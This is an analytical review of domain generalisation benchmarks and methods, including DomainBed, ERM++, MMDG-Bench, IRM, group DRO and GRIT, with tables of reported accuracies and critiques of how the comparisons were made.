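| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| CDANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

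Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method improved on ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but their results support this for only two of the three rules. Under the other, shown in the middle column of their table, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, although a test based on three repetitions has little power.

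The averages also include two datasets on which the methods barely differ. When models were selected using held-out images, all 14 methods scored between 97.6% and 98.2% on Rotated MNIST, and 13 of them scored between 51.4% and 52.1% on Colored MNIST. On the five datasets of real images, CORAL averaged 64.6% and ERM 63.3%. CORAL was ahead on all five, by 0.6 points on DomainNet and by 2.2 on OfficeHome, where both methods had a standard error of only 0.3. CORAL therefore probably had a small, real advantage, and the one-point limit depends partly on which datasets are averaged.

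These results still do not support the published claims of improvement. Nine of the 13 methods compared with ERM scored below it in the first column. CORAL dates from 2016, and ten of the other 12 methods are newer, so the advantage over ERM did not grow over time, and it had not grown in metric learning either. The backbone mattered far more than the method. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average from 62.8% to 66.6%, a gain about four times CORAL's lead.

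Many of the rival methods can also tie with ERM easily, because they add a penalty to the ordinary loss and turn into ERM when the penalty's coefficient is at or near zero. A tie may therefore mean only that the search found a setting where the new idea does almost nothing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that a claim that some method does not beat ERM can hold only for a stated set-up, and that readers must judge whether the set-up is relevant. An average can also hide a large gain on one kind of shift. With oracle selection, IRM beat ERM by 9.9 points on Colored MNIST, a toy problem that IRM's inventors designed.

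### The baseline was under-tuned as well

Within a few years, several published methods had passed the one-point limit, beating ERM by two to four points on DomainBed's five real-image datasets. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) asked how much of that progress ordinary training could match if researchers put as much work into it. DomainBed had tuned ERM's learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, but had barely explored the training length, the starting weights and several common ways of limiting overfitting.

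They made five main changes:

- Weight averaging. The final network uses the average of the weights over the whole training run, which keeps it closer to the pretrained starting point.
- Full data. After using the validation images to set the training length, they train again with those images included.
- Warm start. They train the new classifier for a few hundred steps with the backbone frozen, because the large early gradients of an untrained classifier can damage pretrained features.
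- Automatic length. Training continues until validation accuracy stops rising, then goes on at a lower learning rate, up to four times DomainBed's limit.
- Better starting weights. They replace the standard ImageNet weights with those from AugMix, a training recipe that teaches a network to give consistent answers on distorted copies of an image.

They started from ERM, altered slightly so that the network's normalisation layers also adapt during training. They then added the changes one at a time and averaged accuracy over the five datasets.

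| Change added | Average accuracy (%) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | |
| Weight averaging | 66.0 | 2.3 |
| Full data | 66.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm start | 67.3 | 0.8 |
| Automatic length | 67.6 | 0.3 |
| AugMix starting weights | 68.9 | 1.3 |

How much each change contributes depends on the order in which the changes are added. Using the full data adds 0.5 points as the second change, but removing it from the finished recipe lowers the score by 1.2 points. The total gain of 5.2 points is several times larger than any method's lead in DomainBed's own results, and none of the five changes uses domain labels.

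The best earlier result with a ResNet-50 was 68.1%, from combining two methods called MIRO and SWAD. ERM++ beats it by 0.8 points, but that comparison isn't equal either. Without the AugMix weights, ERM++ reaches 67.6%, half a point short. Teterwak and colleagues also chose AugMix from four candidates by comparing accuracy on the target domains, so some of its 1.3-point gain may come from that selection. The four candidates, all ResNet-50s, averaged between 62.3% and 68.4%. The weights with the lowest average had one of the highest ImageNet accuracies, 80.4%, which counts against a guess by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on performance in new domains. Two studies can also both report using a "ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet" and still differ by six points because of their starting weights.

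More tellingly, other methods add less to ERM++, a stronger baseline, than to ERM. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained one, adds 1.7 points to ERM and 0.5 to ERM++. DiWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, adds 3.8 points to ERM and 0.4 to ERM++. CORAL's lead over ERM also shrinks when both use SWAD, another form of weight averaging. It is then 0.4 points on average and 0.7 on OfficeHome.

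These figures suggest that the newer methods improved on ERM, but largely by doing things that a well-trained baseline would do anyway. Weight averaging could fairly be called a method in its own right rather than part of the baseline, but this changes the conclusion only slightly. Averaging weights helps, and the objectives that researchers designed specially for new domains add little beyond that.

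### Video, sound and vibration

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the same test to networks that combine several kinds of input. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares nine methods, including ERM, on 95 pairings of training and target domains. Of its six datasets, EPIC-Kitchens contains videos of cooking actions in three kitchens, and HAC shows seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Another has vibration and sound recordings of motors under four operating conditions, and the remaining three are for judging sentiment from video, audio and text.

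All methods use the same backbones, data splits and optimisers. The researchers try each method with its default configuration and ten random ones, then choose the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They repeat the training with two more seeds for the chosen configuration and average the results. They train 7,402 networks in total.

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods bring "only marginal improvements" over ERM and that none of them wins consistently. The table covers their ten main comparisons, in which networks are trained on several domains and tested on a new one. The last two columns show the difference from ERM for MOOSA and MBCD, two of the stronger methods. MOOSA adds training tasks, such as predicting one type of input from another. MBCD sometimes hides a type of input during training, and the network also learns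 from a running average of its own weights.

| Task and inputs | ERM (%) | Best method (%) | MOOSA − ERM (pp) | MBCD − ERM (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video + audio | 59.78 | 64.87 | +3.98 | +5.09 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, video + motion | 62.88 | 67.20 | +2.43 | +4.32 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, audio + motion | 57.32 | 62.95 | +5.63 | +5.58 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, all three | 63.02 | 68.09 | +4.49 | +4.32 |
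| HAC, video + audio | 68.93 | 70.95 | +2.02 | +1.24 |
| HAC, video + motion | 68.11 | 71.29 | +3.18 | +2.60 |
| HAC, audio + motion | 55.60 | 58.79 | +1.91 | +3.19 |
| HAC, all three | 67.89 | 71.41 | +2.28 | +3.41 |
| Motor faults, vibration + sound | 69.90 | 78.23 | +8.33 | −0.76 |
| Sentiment, video + audio + text | 65.63 | 66.60 | +0.97 | −3.29 |

The sentiment result can fairly be called "marginal", but the word is hard to defend for motor faults, where MOOSA removes 28% of ERM's errors. The gains can also be compared with the results of networks trained directly on the target domain. On EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, those networks reach 71.05%, and MBCD closes 45% of the gap between ERM and that ceiling. On HAC with the same inputs, they reach 92.81%, and MOOSA closes only 8% of the gap.

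Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the target results exaggerates the gain over ERM but doesn't account for all of it. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each beat ERM in all ten comparisons, MOOSA by 3.5 points on average.

Two findings are better reasons for caution. On HAC with video and audio, MOOSA's lead of 2.02 points is about the size of the variation between seeds, with standard deviations of 1.26 for MOOSA and 1.59 for ERM. Still, MOOSA ranked first or second with each of the three seeds, while ERM ranked between fifth and seventh, so the lead is probably not pure luck. The gains also shrank when Dong and colleagues repeated the video-and-audio tests with transformer backbones, using ERM and four of the other methods. The best lead over ERM fell to 0.69 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1.50 on HAC, and MOOSA dropped below ERM on both.

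MBCD's baseline is also plain ERM, without the changes in ERM++. Weight averaging alone added 2.3 points on images, and MBCD relies on a version of it. Some of MBCD's lead might disappear if ERM used weight averaging too, but Dong and colleagues did not report that comparison.

The tuning budget, on the other hand, may hide gains. Dong and colleagues concede that ten random trials might not find each method's best settings, but argue that this can't explain the small gains because ERM has the same handicap. That doesn't quite follow, because an equal budget tends to favour the method with fewer settings to tune, which here is ERM.

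Their other conclusion, that no method wins consistently, is better supported. Four methods share the ten first places. MBCD takes three of them, yet comes last of nine on motor faults and falls 3.3 points below ERM on sentiment. GMP ranks second on motor faults but also falls 3.3 points below ERM on sentiment. These swings far exceed the variation between seeds measured on HAC, and they don't depend on what counts as marginal. An engineer who chose MBCD for its results on kitchen data would do worse than with ERM on motor faults. However, MOOSA never ranks below fourth in the ten comparisons, so a method can dependably improve on ERM with the main backbones without always being the best. An independent test of MOOSA would help, since the benchmark's lead author also created that method.

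More varied training data brought larger gains than any method. On EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, ERM's score rose from 51.25% to 59.78% when it trained on two kitchens instead of one, a gain of 8.5 points compared with MBCD's 5.1. On motor faults, it rose from 42.63% to 69.90% with three operating conditions instead of one. The extra domains also added examples, so variety may not explain all of the gains. Pretraining could matter even more, but only for some shifts. The image-and-text network CLIP scored 91.08% on HAC without training on any of its domains, twenty points above MOOSA, but only 32.95% on EPIC-Kitchens.

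### Phone sensors

The study with the most training runs, 410,400, is *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026). The task is to recognise from a phone's motion sensors whether its owner is walking, running or climbing stairs. One test trains the network on five datasets and evaluates it on a sixth, with new people and new phones. The other trains it on data from three positions on the body and evaluates it on a fourth, such as the shin.

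The study crossed 13 training objectives, including ERM and ERM++, with five ways of initialising the network and four versions of its architecture. It ran each of the 260 combinations on four networks with three seeds. All tuning used only data from the training domains.

Changing the objective alone helped very little. Across datasets, none of the 12 alternative objectives significantly beat ERM, and several were significantly worse. Across body positions, none differed significantly from ERM. ERM++ scored highest across datasets, but its 0.8-point lead was not significant. Its much larger gain on images may depend on pretraining, since several of its changes protect pretrained features and the networks here started from random weights.

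Changing the architecture worked better. A module called DDG, which builds new filters for each input from learned templates, raised accuracy across datasets by a significant 1.4 points. On one of the four networks, a transformer, it added 5.7 points across datasets and 6.5 across positions. A benchmark like DomainBed keeps the architecture fixed for fairness, so it cannot measure this kind of gain.

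Napoli and Borin also report that combinations do better than single changes. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% across datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. Across positions, ERM++ with DDG and a form of self-supervised pretraining reached 52.5%, a lead of 4.9 points. However, these are the best of 260 combinations, and they were ranked by accuracy on the target domains, so a practitioner without target labels could not have known which to pick.

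The same problem affects their evidence that the components reinforce one another. They averaged the gains of the ten best set-ups with one change, the ten best with two and the ten best with three, and got 0.82, 2.52 and 2.31 points across datasets. But there are only 19 ways to make one change, against 96 for two and 144 for three. The ten best of 96 would look better than the ten best of 19 even if the second change did nothing. The evidence for DDG itself is stronger, because only a quarter of all combinations include it, yet it appears in all ten of the best across datasets and nine of the ten best across positions.

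### When the comparison is unfair to the new method

Unequal conditions can also make a new method look worse than it is. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, examined a method that borrows an idea from curved geometry. Each training domain i gets its own learned number c_i, which the inventors of such schemes think of as a curvature, and training divides the embedding h of every image from that domain by its square root:

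$$z = \frac{h}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

Gupta and Sethi trained 384 networks, one for each combination of six versions of the procedure, four DomainBed datasets, four target domains per dataset and four seeds. The full method scored below ERM on every dataset, by 1.61 points on average. Their main statistical test treats each dataset as a single observation. With four observations, its p-value can't fall below 0.125, even when all the differences have the same sign, so they rightly do not claim that the method is worse.

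One control condition suggests where the deficit came from. It used the new method's training code but kept the scaling constant and switched off all the extra loss terms. On average, this stripped-down version scored 1.65 points below ERM, almost exactly as far below as the full method. The code differs from DomainBed's ERM in several routine ways, such as limiting the size of the gradients and updating the normalisation layers' statistics six times per step instead of once. Those details can account for the whole average loss, and the curvature idea seems to have had hardly any net effect. Without this control, a reader comparing the full method with ERM would have wrongly attributed the loss to the curvature idea.

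The idea did not get much of a trial anyway. A programming error kept one loss term at zero throughout. Another term, meant to respond to curvature, multiplies the variance of the scaled embeddings' lengths by c_i, and the number cancels:

$$c_i\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\left\|\frac{h}{\sqrt{c_i}}\right\|\right) = \mathrm{Var}(\|h\|)$$

The network ignores the scaling when it makes predictions. Comparing separate numbers for each domain with one shared number isolates the central idea, and the shared number scored 0.13 points higher. Gupta and Sethi found the two equivalent on average to within one point. They tested a version they built themselves rather than a published competitor, so the result doesn't show a published gain disappearing. They also warn against reading it as evidence about networks that actually compute in curved space.

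### A gain from a new optimiser

DomainBed's results cover only 13 rival methods, none newer than 2020, so researchers with newer methods can accept all of those results and still claim progress. Cho, Kim and Kim make such a claim for GENIE in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2025). GENIE changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, but not the training objective. They report that GENIE outperformed established optimisers on DomainBed's five real-image datasets and improved existing domain generalisation methods when combined with them.

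Their argument starts from a ratio R, which compares the expected fall in loss on fresh data with the expected fall on the training data after one update. Let n be the number of training examples, w_j the share of the total squared gradient that belongs to weight j, and r_j that weight's signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when different examples pull the weight in the same direction. For ordinary gradient descent,

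$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j + 1/n}$$

A weight with a large but noisy gradient lowers R. GENIE rescales the updates so that each weight's influence depends on r_j rather than the size of its gradient. In an invented example, a network has two weights and 100 training examples. Weight A has 90% of the squared gradient and r_j = 0.01, while weight B has 10% and r_j = 0.19. Ordinary gradient descent gives R = 0.55, so only about half of the improvement on the training data carries over to fresh data. GENIE's rescaling raises R to 0.91.

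The fresh data in this formula come from the same distribution as the training data, so the formula addresses ordinary overfitting and does not directly cover a new domain. If every training image of a cow has grass behind it, different images will all push the model towards using the grass, and the ratio for the weights that respond to grass will be high. Cho and colleagues present the link between balanced updates and better generalisation as a conjecture, so the case for GENIE under domain shift depends on the experiments. The working algorithm also adds random noise to the updates and randomly skips some of them, so its results reflect these additions as well as the rescaling.

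None of these comparisons independently tests GENIE. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Napoli and Borin included it, and DomainBed's 2021 results predate it. A useful test would compare GENIE with both ERM++ and plain ERM, starting every method from the same weights and applying weight averaging to each, because much of the advantage of MIRO and DiWA disappeared under those conditions.

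## The case that methods work when built for the shift at hand

An average over unrelated datasets can hide a large gain on one of them. In the DomainBed study, with oracle selection, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) beat ERM by 9.9 points on Colored MNIST, a toy task with coloured digits. That gain adds only 1.4 points to the average over seven datasets, and IRM still finished 1.8 points behind ERM on that average. It must therefore have trailed ERM by almost four points, on average, on the other six datasets. The averages alone make IRM look like a failure, although it helped a great deal with one kind of shift.

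Researchers who defend specialised methods expect this pattern. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, start from an older theoretical point that no rule for learning from the source can control the error on the target without some information relating the two. A method can therefore be expected to help only where its assumption about what stays constant holds. They attribute weak results on standard benchmarks partly to a mismatch between the assumptions and the shifts in the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the same kind of perturbation of the training data can raise or lower a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature, depending on how strong the correlation is and which feature is easier to separate. On this view, researchers should try to explain the eight-point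 gain on motor-fault diagnosis in MMDG-Bench, which is hidden when it is averaged with sentiment scores.

### Why ERM fails on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built Colored MNIST for *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every set. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. With the two training sets pooled equally, the images divide as follows:

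| Cues that agree with the label | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75 | 7.5 |
| Colour only | 21.25 | 2.5 |
| Shape only | 11.25 | 67.5 |
| Neither | 3.75 | 22.5 |

A rule that follows colour is right on 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, while a rule that follows shape is right on 75% of both. When the two cues disagree in training, colour is right about two times out of three, so the rule with the fewest training errors always follows colour. Bad tuning therefore doesn't explain ERM's poor test score. The network learned something close to the best rule for its training data, but the link between colour and label is reversed in the test set.

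The flipped labels limit any rule that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. Ignoring colour is the right policy only for this shift. If the test set had kept the training colours, the shape rule would have been ten points less accurate than the colour rule.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The two training sets contain a clue that ERM loses by pooling them: colour is more reliable in one than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. IRM uses this clue. It looks for an embedding φ and a classifier w such that w is the best possible classifier on φ in every training environment e at once:

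$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

R^e is the average loss in environment e. If φ contains only colour, the best classifier assigns 80% probability to its predicted label in one training set and 90% in the other, so no single classifier satisfies the constraint. If φ contains only shape, the best classifier assigns 75% in both.

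The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here φ outputs the final score directly, and w is the number 1. The gradient measures whether scaling the score up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the score is not optimal there, and the penalty grows.

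The necessary size of λ can be calculated from the dataset's percentages. A colour rule with 85% confidence is too confident in the first training set and not confident enough in the second, so its penalty, the sum of its squared gradients, is about 0.015 before it is multiplied by λ. A shape rule with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its ordinary loss is about 0.28 higher across the two sets. The colour rule therefore has the lower overall score until λ reaches roughly 20.

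IRM worked when its penalty was strong enough. Over ten runs, it averaged 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on the test set. ERM scored 17.1% on the test set, and a network trained on greyscale images, which could not use colour, scored 73.0%. IRM therefore closed 89% of the gap between ERM and the greyscale network.

In DomainBed, however, IRM's lead on this dataset nearly disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used held-out training images to choose among trained models. This is to be expected, because the colour rule is 85% accurate on such images and the shape rule only 75%.

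Training can also get stuck. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public attempt to reproduce the experiment, came close to the published accuracy after a search over many settings, but training was unstable from seed to seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. A constant score of zero incurs no penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the ordinary loss to rule out such solutions, since it is 0.69 for a constant guess and 0.56 for the shape rule, but the network does not always get past them.

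*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports a loss of 0.69 for IRMv1 in both training and testing on two versions of Colored MNIST. When the researchers enforced the same constraint with a different optimisation procedure, IRMv1's test loss on the second version fell to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM. On the first version it stayed at 0.69, still far below ERM's 1.44. Some of IRM's failures therefore come from the optimisation procedure and are not evidence against the principle.

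### Training against the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs more information than IRM. Someone must divide the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and suspected spurious feature. Training then minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

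Here θ stands for the network's weights and n_g for the number of examples in group g. If the value is low, the average loss stays low however the groups' proportions change, because the average over any mixture of groups can't exceed the loss of the worst group in it.

Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' dataset of birds on swapped backgrounds, suits this objective. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last group has only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss, so classifying it correctly lowers the loss that ERM minimizes only slightly.

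Group DRO did not work at first because a large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero. The objective then has nothing left to correct, although the network still fails on new examples from that group. Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. They used Waterbirds and two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. The task in CelebA is to identify hair colour in celebrity portraits, few of which show blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

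| Dataset | Training | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

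Comparing the two methods under identical training would be misleading here. With early stopping for both, group DRO leads by 79 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but early stopping ruins ERM's accuracy on that measure, and nobody who cared about the worst group would train ERM that way. Comparing each method's best reported result gives group DRO a lead of 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. These gains are far too large to attribute to tuning, especially as Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO. Group DRO's average accuracy was between one and four points lower than ERM's.

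The grouping matters as much as the objective. Suppose the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training sets. Even in the less favourable set, colour predicts the label 80% of the time, so minimising the worse loss still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under some technical conditions, training against the worst environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and no weighting of these two sets brings colour's accuracy below 80%. Suppose instead that the groups are combinations of colour and label. The colour rule then gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, while the shape rule gets 75% right in all four, so group DRO should favour shape.

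### GRIT as a test case

Bai, Currie and colleagues describe a newer, four-step method in *GRIT* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). It instead takes its information from what they call invariant pairs. Each pair consists of two inputs that share everything relevant to the task but differ in something the network should ignore, such as photographs of the same bird against two backgrounds.

1. Pass both members of each pair through a fixed pretrained network and subtract one embedding from the other, which gives a difference δ for each pair.
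2. Find the r directions in which these differences are largest, using the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix.
3. Remove those directions from every embedding.
4. Train a linear classifier on what is left, with ERM or any other objective.

The obvious alternative is a consistency penalty, which leaves the embeddings alone and discourages the classifier from giving different scores to the two members of a pair. For a classifier with weights w and k pairs, it adds

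$$\frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (w^\top \delta_j)^2$$

to the loss. The two approaches differ when the pairs are imperfect. Take an invented embedding with two numbers, for size and redness, and two pairs whose differences are (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2). With r = 1, GRIT removes redness completely and leaves size untouched. The penalty discourages the use of redness 400 times as strongly as that of size, but it does discourage both, and a λ large enough to suppress redness may also suppress some useful information.

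Bai and colleagues added 256 pairs to Colored MNIST, each showing one digit in both colours, and 240 pairs to Waterbirds, each showing one bird on land and on water. In Waterbirds, they replaced the 240 original images of birds on the "wrong" background with members of these pairs, so every method trained on the same labelled images. All methods used the same frozen CLIP embeddings and differed only in the classifier on top. The table gives test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, averaged over ten seeds, for four of the eight objectives. Like IRM, Fishr penalises differences between training environments, but it measures them by the variance of the gradients.

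| Objective | MNIST, plain (%) | MNIST, penalty (%) | MNIST, GRIT (%) | Birds, plain (%) | Birds, penalty (%) | Birds, GRIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.02 | 57.16 | 67.89 | 52.69 | 66.84 | 70.09 |
| IRMv1 | 59.89 | 61.28 | 70.27 | 47.78 | 77.86 | 78.78 |
| Fishr | 65.28 | 65.33 | 68.91 | 47.16 | 76.72 | 80.84 |
| Group DRO | 30.90 | 61.51 | 68.01 | 79.83 | 81.66 | 81.91 |

The plain columns are some of the best evidence that methods work where their assumptions hold. IRMv1 beat ERM by 43 points on Colored MNIST and lost to it by 5 on Waterbirds. Fishr's results were similar. Group DRO gained 14 points on Colored MNIST, where its groups recorded the training set and the label but not the colour. It gained 27 points on Waterbirds, where its groups recorded the background.

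The choice of environments is a plausible explanation for the Waterbirds losses. IRMv1 and Fishr used the two backgrounds as environments, and waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training images on land and 85% of those on water. The best guess for a hard-to-identify bird therefore depends on the background, so a classifier based on the bird alone may not be optimal in both environments. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because it is designed so that the label's relation to shape is the same in every environment.

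### How much of GRIT's gain survives depends on the baseline

GRIT reached 67.89% accuracy on Colored MNIST, almost 51 points above ERM's 17.02%, but ERM had no access to the pairs. GRIT's lead was 10.7 points over the consistency penalty, which used the same pairs, and 2.6 points over plain Fishr, which used no pairs but did know which training set each image came from.

On Waterbirds, GRIT added 17.4 points to ERM, but this was still almost ten points below plain group DRO, so group labels helped more than the 240 pairs. When Bai and colleagues combined GRIT with group DRO, the combination scored 2.08 points higher than group DRO alone (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.12) and 0.25 points higher than group DRO with the consistency penalty (−0.44 to 0.95).

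The first interval supports the claim that pairs help even when group labels are available. The second does not support the claim that removing directions uses the pairs better than a simple penalty does. The evidence for that claim is stronger on Colored MNIST, where GRIT with group DRO scored 6.50 points higher than the penalty (interval 5.99 to 7.02). Across both datasets and all eight objectives, GRIT had the higher average in 15 of 16 comparisons. However, the intervals cover only variation between training seeds, and a new set of pairs could shift the results by more.

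Model selection also helped. For Colored MNIST, Bai and colleagues coloured the same held-out digits in three ways, with colour contradicting the label in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases, and chose the settings with the best accuracy on the worst of the three. In the third version, the colour rule is right 70% of the time and the shape rule 75%, so this procedure favours shape. With only the first two versions, it would have favoured colour, by 80% to 75%. Every method used this procedure, and ERM still scored 17%, so selection cannot account for GRIT's gain. But a practitioner would need some validation data in which the spurious correlation was weaker than in training.

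A third dataset, UrbanCars, shows how narrow the protection can be. The task is to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and an object beside the car match the label in 95% of training images. Bai and colleagues gave GRIT 256 pairs in which the background changed, the object changed, or the background changed in half the pairs and the object in the other half.

| Pairs | Background misleading (%) | Object misleading (%) | Worst group (%) |
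|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 background | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| 128 of each | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |
| 256 object | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |

Background pairs nearly doubled accuracy when the background was misleading but lowered it by almost eight points when the object was misleading. A network taught to ignore one spurious cue may rely more on the other, so a developer who protects against a known correlation can make the classifier more vulnerable to an unnoticed one.

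The ERM row also understates how well ordinary training can do. When Bai and colleagues trained ERM with GRIT's learning rate and weight decay, its accuracy with a misleading object rose from 76.0% to 82.5%, only 2.6 points behind mixed-pair GRIT. Worst-group accuracy hardly moved, at 20.6%, so GRIT's much larger gain on that measure comes from the method itself. That gain also depends on the validation rule. When they chose models by accuracy weighted towards the training mix, GRIT's worst-group score with mixed pairs fell from 71.9% to 51.7%.

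### When invariance penalties fail in theory

The main theoretical objection concerns how many training environments IRM needs. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and d_e others have a relationship that changes between environments. They assumed unlimited data, so their results concern the objective itself. If the embedding and the mixing of features are linear, IRM finds the right solution when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, it generally selects a solution that uses the changing features.

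A small example shows why. Two unreliable features, such as the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, average 1 and 3 for cows in the first training environment and 3 and 1 in the second. The averages for camels are the negatives of these, and the noise is equal throughout. Each feature's usefulness changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both. The sum therefore looks invariant, and IRM's criterion does not rule it out. In a new environment where both features average −1 for cows, a classifier that relied on the sum would tend to mistake cows for camels. Including that environment in the training data would have shown that the sum is not invariant.

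Colored MNIST is on the easy side of this limit because it has one unreliable feature and two training environments. Photographs differ in lighting, background, viewpoint, camera and much else, but a typical benchmark offers only three to five training domains. Real networks are not linear, so the theorem does not apply exactly to either case, but it offers a good explanation for why success on Colored MNIST did not carry over to DomainBed's photographs.

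The result is worse for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the unreliable features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. It has a tiny penalty and matches the ideal invariant classifier on almost all the training data. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ERM, and if the correlations there reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly everything wrong. The number of examples needed to tell it apart from the ideal classifier grows exponentially with d_e. They add that ERM could be expected to do just as well if the training environments were varied enough to cover every possible test environment.

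This proves that bad solutions exist which the penalty cannot detect, so a low penalty does not guarantee robustness. It does not prove that training finds them, and on Colored MNIST training often finds a good one. But experiments have also shown IRM failing on the kind of shift it was built for. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues found its performance "dramatically degraded" when the spurious correlation was strong.

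Jalaldoust and Bareinboim respond to such problems with a different assumption. They let the relationship between inputs and labels change only through the distribution of a hidden variable. In a survey, for example, the mix of respondents may change while each kind of person keeps answering the same way. They then train against the worst target that this assumption allows. Their method reached 76% on Colored MNIST, while IRM, group DRO and ERM all scored about 10%. (The expected accuracy of a rule based on shape is only 75% on the original data, so the extra point may be due to chance or a difference in how the data was constructed.) On the photographs and drawings of PACS and OfficeHome, where they say the assumption holds only approximately, they describe the results as competitive. A huge gain on a problem that fits the assumption and a modest result elsewhere is again what we would expect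 if methods work when built for the shift at hand. However, IRM's score of 10% here, against the 66.9% originally reported, shows how much a competing method's result depends on who tunes it.

### Simple remedies that use the same information

The practical objection to complex methods is that anyone with group labels can instead use data balancing, a much simpler method that gives each group equal influence on ordinary training. On Colored MNIST, this means giving the 15% of training images whose colour contradicts their label a weight of 5.7, compared with 1 for the rest. Colour then agrees with the label in half of the weighted data and carries no information about it, so a model trained with ERM has to use shape. This toy problem therefore needs IRM only if nobody has recorded the colours.

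Reweighting or subsampling can balance the groups in Waterbirds. Reweighting keeps all 4,795 images and gives each waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. But a network that fits every training image has almost no loss left to reweight, and the same difficulty arose with group DRO. Subsampling draws 56 images from each group, which avoids the extreme weights but leaves only 224 images.

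Last-layer retraining can avoid that loss. It trains the whole network on all the data with ERM, freezes the embedding φ, and refits only the final classifier w on a small balanced set. A linear classifier has far fewer weights to learn than the full network, so a few hundred images may be enough. Bai and colleagues cite as a precedent the 2023 paper "Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson.

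Bai and colleagues' experiments give the idea some indirect support. They kept the embeddings frozen, so group DRO's 27-point gain over ERM on Waterbirds came entirely from fitting the last layer differently. CLIP's embeddings already contained the information needed to recognise a waterbird on land, but ERM's classifier used it poorly. A large gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a method has learned a better representation.

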